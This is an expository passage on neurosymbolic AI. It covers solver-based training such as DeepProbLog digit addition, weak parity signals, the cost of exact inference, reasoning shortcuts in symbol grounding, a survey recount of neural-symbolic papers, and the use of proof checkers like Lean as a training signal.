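Huh (2026), in *Open Problem*, describes a less conventional design for completing the table of an operation, such as addition on a clock face, when some entries are missing. To predict whether a combined with b equals c, the network multiplies three learned matrices, one for each symbol. Training also penalises the total curvature of the loss. For a complete table with n symbols, this penalty cannot fall below 3n², or 432 for a clock with twelve hours, and only tables with the structure of a group reach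 that minimum. Gradient descent can therefore move towards associativity, the rule that (a + b) + c = a + (b + c). In experiments the method recovered exact tables from partial ones, though no one has proved how many entries it needs. The multiplications break the principle of simple units but help the network learn, which counts against the idea that such departures must reduce learning ability. However, the design suits only one kind of structure.

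### Keeping the solver out of the gradient

Another way around the problem is to leave the rules in an ordinary program and train only a network that supplies its inputs. The standard example is digit addition, which Manhaeve and colleagues introduced with their system DeepProbLog in 2018. Each training example is two pictures of handwritten digits and their sum, with no label for either picture.

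Suppose the sum is 3. For the first picture, the network gives a probability of 0.5 to the digit 1, 0.3 to 2 and 0.2 to 7. For the second, it gives 0.4 to 1 and 0.6 to 2. The solver lists the pairs that add up to 3, and only two have a non-zero probability: (1, 2), with 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and (2, 1), with 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. Dividing each by their total of 0.42 gives 0.71 and 0.29, which serve as labels for the network.

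| Digit in the first picture | Network's probability | Label from the solver | Change training asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | +0.21 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.29 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.20 |

With a softmax output and the cross-entropy loss, the last column also gives the direction in which gradient descent moves the scores. This gives the same result as differentiating the probability of the correct sum, even though the solver only listed pairs. The method needs neither the soft truth values of fuzzy logic nor the substitute gradient of the straight-through method.

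*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) calls it a misconception that the symbolic part must be differentiable. Training needs gradients for the network's weights, but several methods get them without differentiating the reasoning. In abductive learning, a logic program revises the network's guesses until they fit the rules, and the network then trains on the revised guesses as labels. Other methods call a symbolic solver again with slightly altered inputs and estimate a gradient from how its answers change.

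Bader and Hitzler's survey excluded such hybrids and covered only integrated systems, in which symbolic processing arises from the network itself. Solver-based training therefore avoids the trade-off they described without refuting it. A standard network can be trained by ordinary backpropagation, with rules as expressive as the solver allows, but the rules are not stored in the network.

#### Weak signals and long computations

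Even a perfect solver can leave the network with almost nothing to learn from. In an experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, each example had k pictures of a line sloping up or down, and the label gave only the parity of the slopes. Training on that label worked for one or two pictures but failed for three, even after 20,000 steps. When they also trained the network on the slope in each picture, it learned quickly.

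In that experiment a second network had to learn the parity rule, but giving the rule to a solver instead would not restore the signal. Suppose there are three pictures of lines, labelled as having an even number that slope down. If the network gives "up" a probability of 0.5 for the first picture and 0.6 for each of the others, the solver raises the first picture's probability only to 0.52. With ten other pictures instead of two, it rises only to 0.50000005.

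The solver can also take too long. Two digits have 100 combinations, but two eight-digit numbers have 10^16. Addition is manageable because a solver can work column by column, but many rules have no such shortcut. Computing the exact probability that a set of rules holds is as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula, and nobody knows an efficient general method for doing that. Marra and colleagues list ways to reduce the work, such as sampling some solutions or computing upper and lower bounds that narrow until time runs out. However, approximate answers give the network a different training signal and may weaken the guarantees.

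#### Right answers with wrong meanings

The network can also satisfy every rule while its symbols mean something other than their names suggest, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that has to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If training checks only whether the car stops, the network may classify pedestrians as red lights too. The car still stops when it should, but if a new rule lets it pass a red light in an emergency when no pedestrian is present, it may drive at a pedestrian it has misclassified.

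Digit addition can have shortcuts as well. Suppose every training example pairs an even digit with an odd one. A network could then read each even digit as one higher and each odd digit as one lower, so that 4 + 7 becomes 5 + 6. Every sum would be correct even though the network misread every digit. The error would appear only with two even digits or two odd digits, as when 2 + 4 becomes 3 + 5. Training on all pairs of digits rules out this shortcut.

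Marra and colleagues describe a variant that more examples cannot fix. The only information given about three pictures of digits is that the first two digits add up to the third. Reading every picture as 0 always satisfies this rule, because 0 + 0 = 0.

According to Marconato and colleagues, the risk depends on the rules, the coverage of the training data, the functions the network can learn and the loss. Changing the neural-symbolic architecture is not enough to remove it. Labelling the individual symbols is the most direct remedy, but solver-based training was supposed to make those labels unnecessary. Other remedies include training on several tasks with different rules at once. Marconato and colleagues still consider finding an effective remedy that needs few resources an open problem.

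### The 2021 recount

Sixteen years after the 2005 survey, Saker, Hitzler and colleagues used its categories to sort 43 research papers on neural-symbolic systems that five leading AI conferences had published from 2011 to 2020. Forty of the papers had appeared since 2017. All 43 used standard architectures. Of these, 22 involved first-order logic, 3 involved propositional logic, and 18 used symbols without formal logic, whereas most work in 2005 had been propositional. Saker and colleagues recall McCarthy's complaint about a "propositional fixation" and take the new count as a sign of improved capabilities.

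The count refutes one reading of the old claim, that researchers need non-standard networks to combine learning with first-order logic. It is weaker evidence on whether the networks themselves hold first-order knowledge. In nine of the papers, a network is a subroutine of a symbolic problem solver, as in the Go program AlphaGo, and in thirteen a network passes its output to a symbolic reasoner. No paper was classified as embedding symbolic reasoning inside a neural engine, the category closest to what the 2005 survey discussed.

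The selection of papers also favours standard networks. Deep learning dominated these conferences, and Saker and colleagues acknowledge that papers on other designs may have appeared elsewhere. They define a standard network as a widely used architecture that passes real numbers between units computing simple functions. This is looser than the original definition because it omits small activation ranges and limited recursion. A count of papers also does not measure how well any of the systems learned.

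In *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?*, Hamilton, Nayak and colleagues (2022) reviewed which language systems met goals such as reasoning, learning from little data and handling unfamiliar inputs. Systems that compiled logic into the network met the most goals, and the type of neural architecture had no clear relationship to success. If systems that departed from the standard design reliably lost their ability to learn, some such relationship would be likely, although the review compared published studies that differed in many other ways.

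### Proofs for a separate checker

The division of labour between network and solver has gone furthest in mathematics. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the rules. It handles variables, quantifiers and terms nested to any depth without any learning. A language model writes the proofs, and the checker's verdicts can also serve as its training signal, since reinforcement learning requires only a record of which attempts succeeded. Marra and colleagues name Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and systems that combine language models with Lean as prominent examples.

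The checker rejects any wrong step, so the model can make many mistakes on the way to a correct proof. This avoids much of the computation in solver-based training, because the network does the searching, and checking a finished proof is usually far easier than searching for one. The problem of meaning remains, because the checker does not test whether the formal statement is the theorem people had in mind. In Lean's main library, for example, dividing any number by zero gives zero, so a careless statement about fractions can be provable for the wrong reason.

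The network still has to handle some structure itself. A Lean proof contains many nested terms and variables, and the checker will usually reject it if one name is in the wrong place. The transformer has to get those bindings right often enough for some attempts to succeed, using the approximate mechanisms it learned in training.
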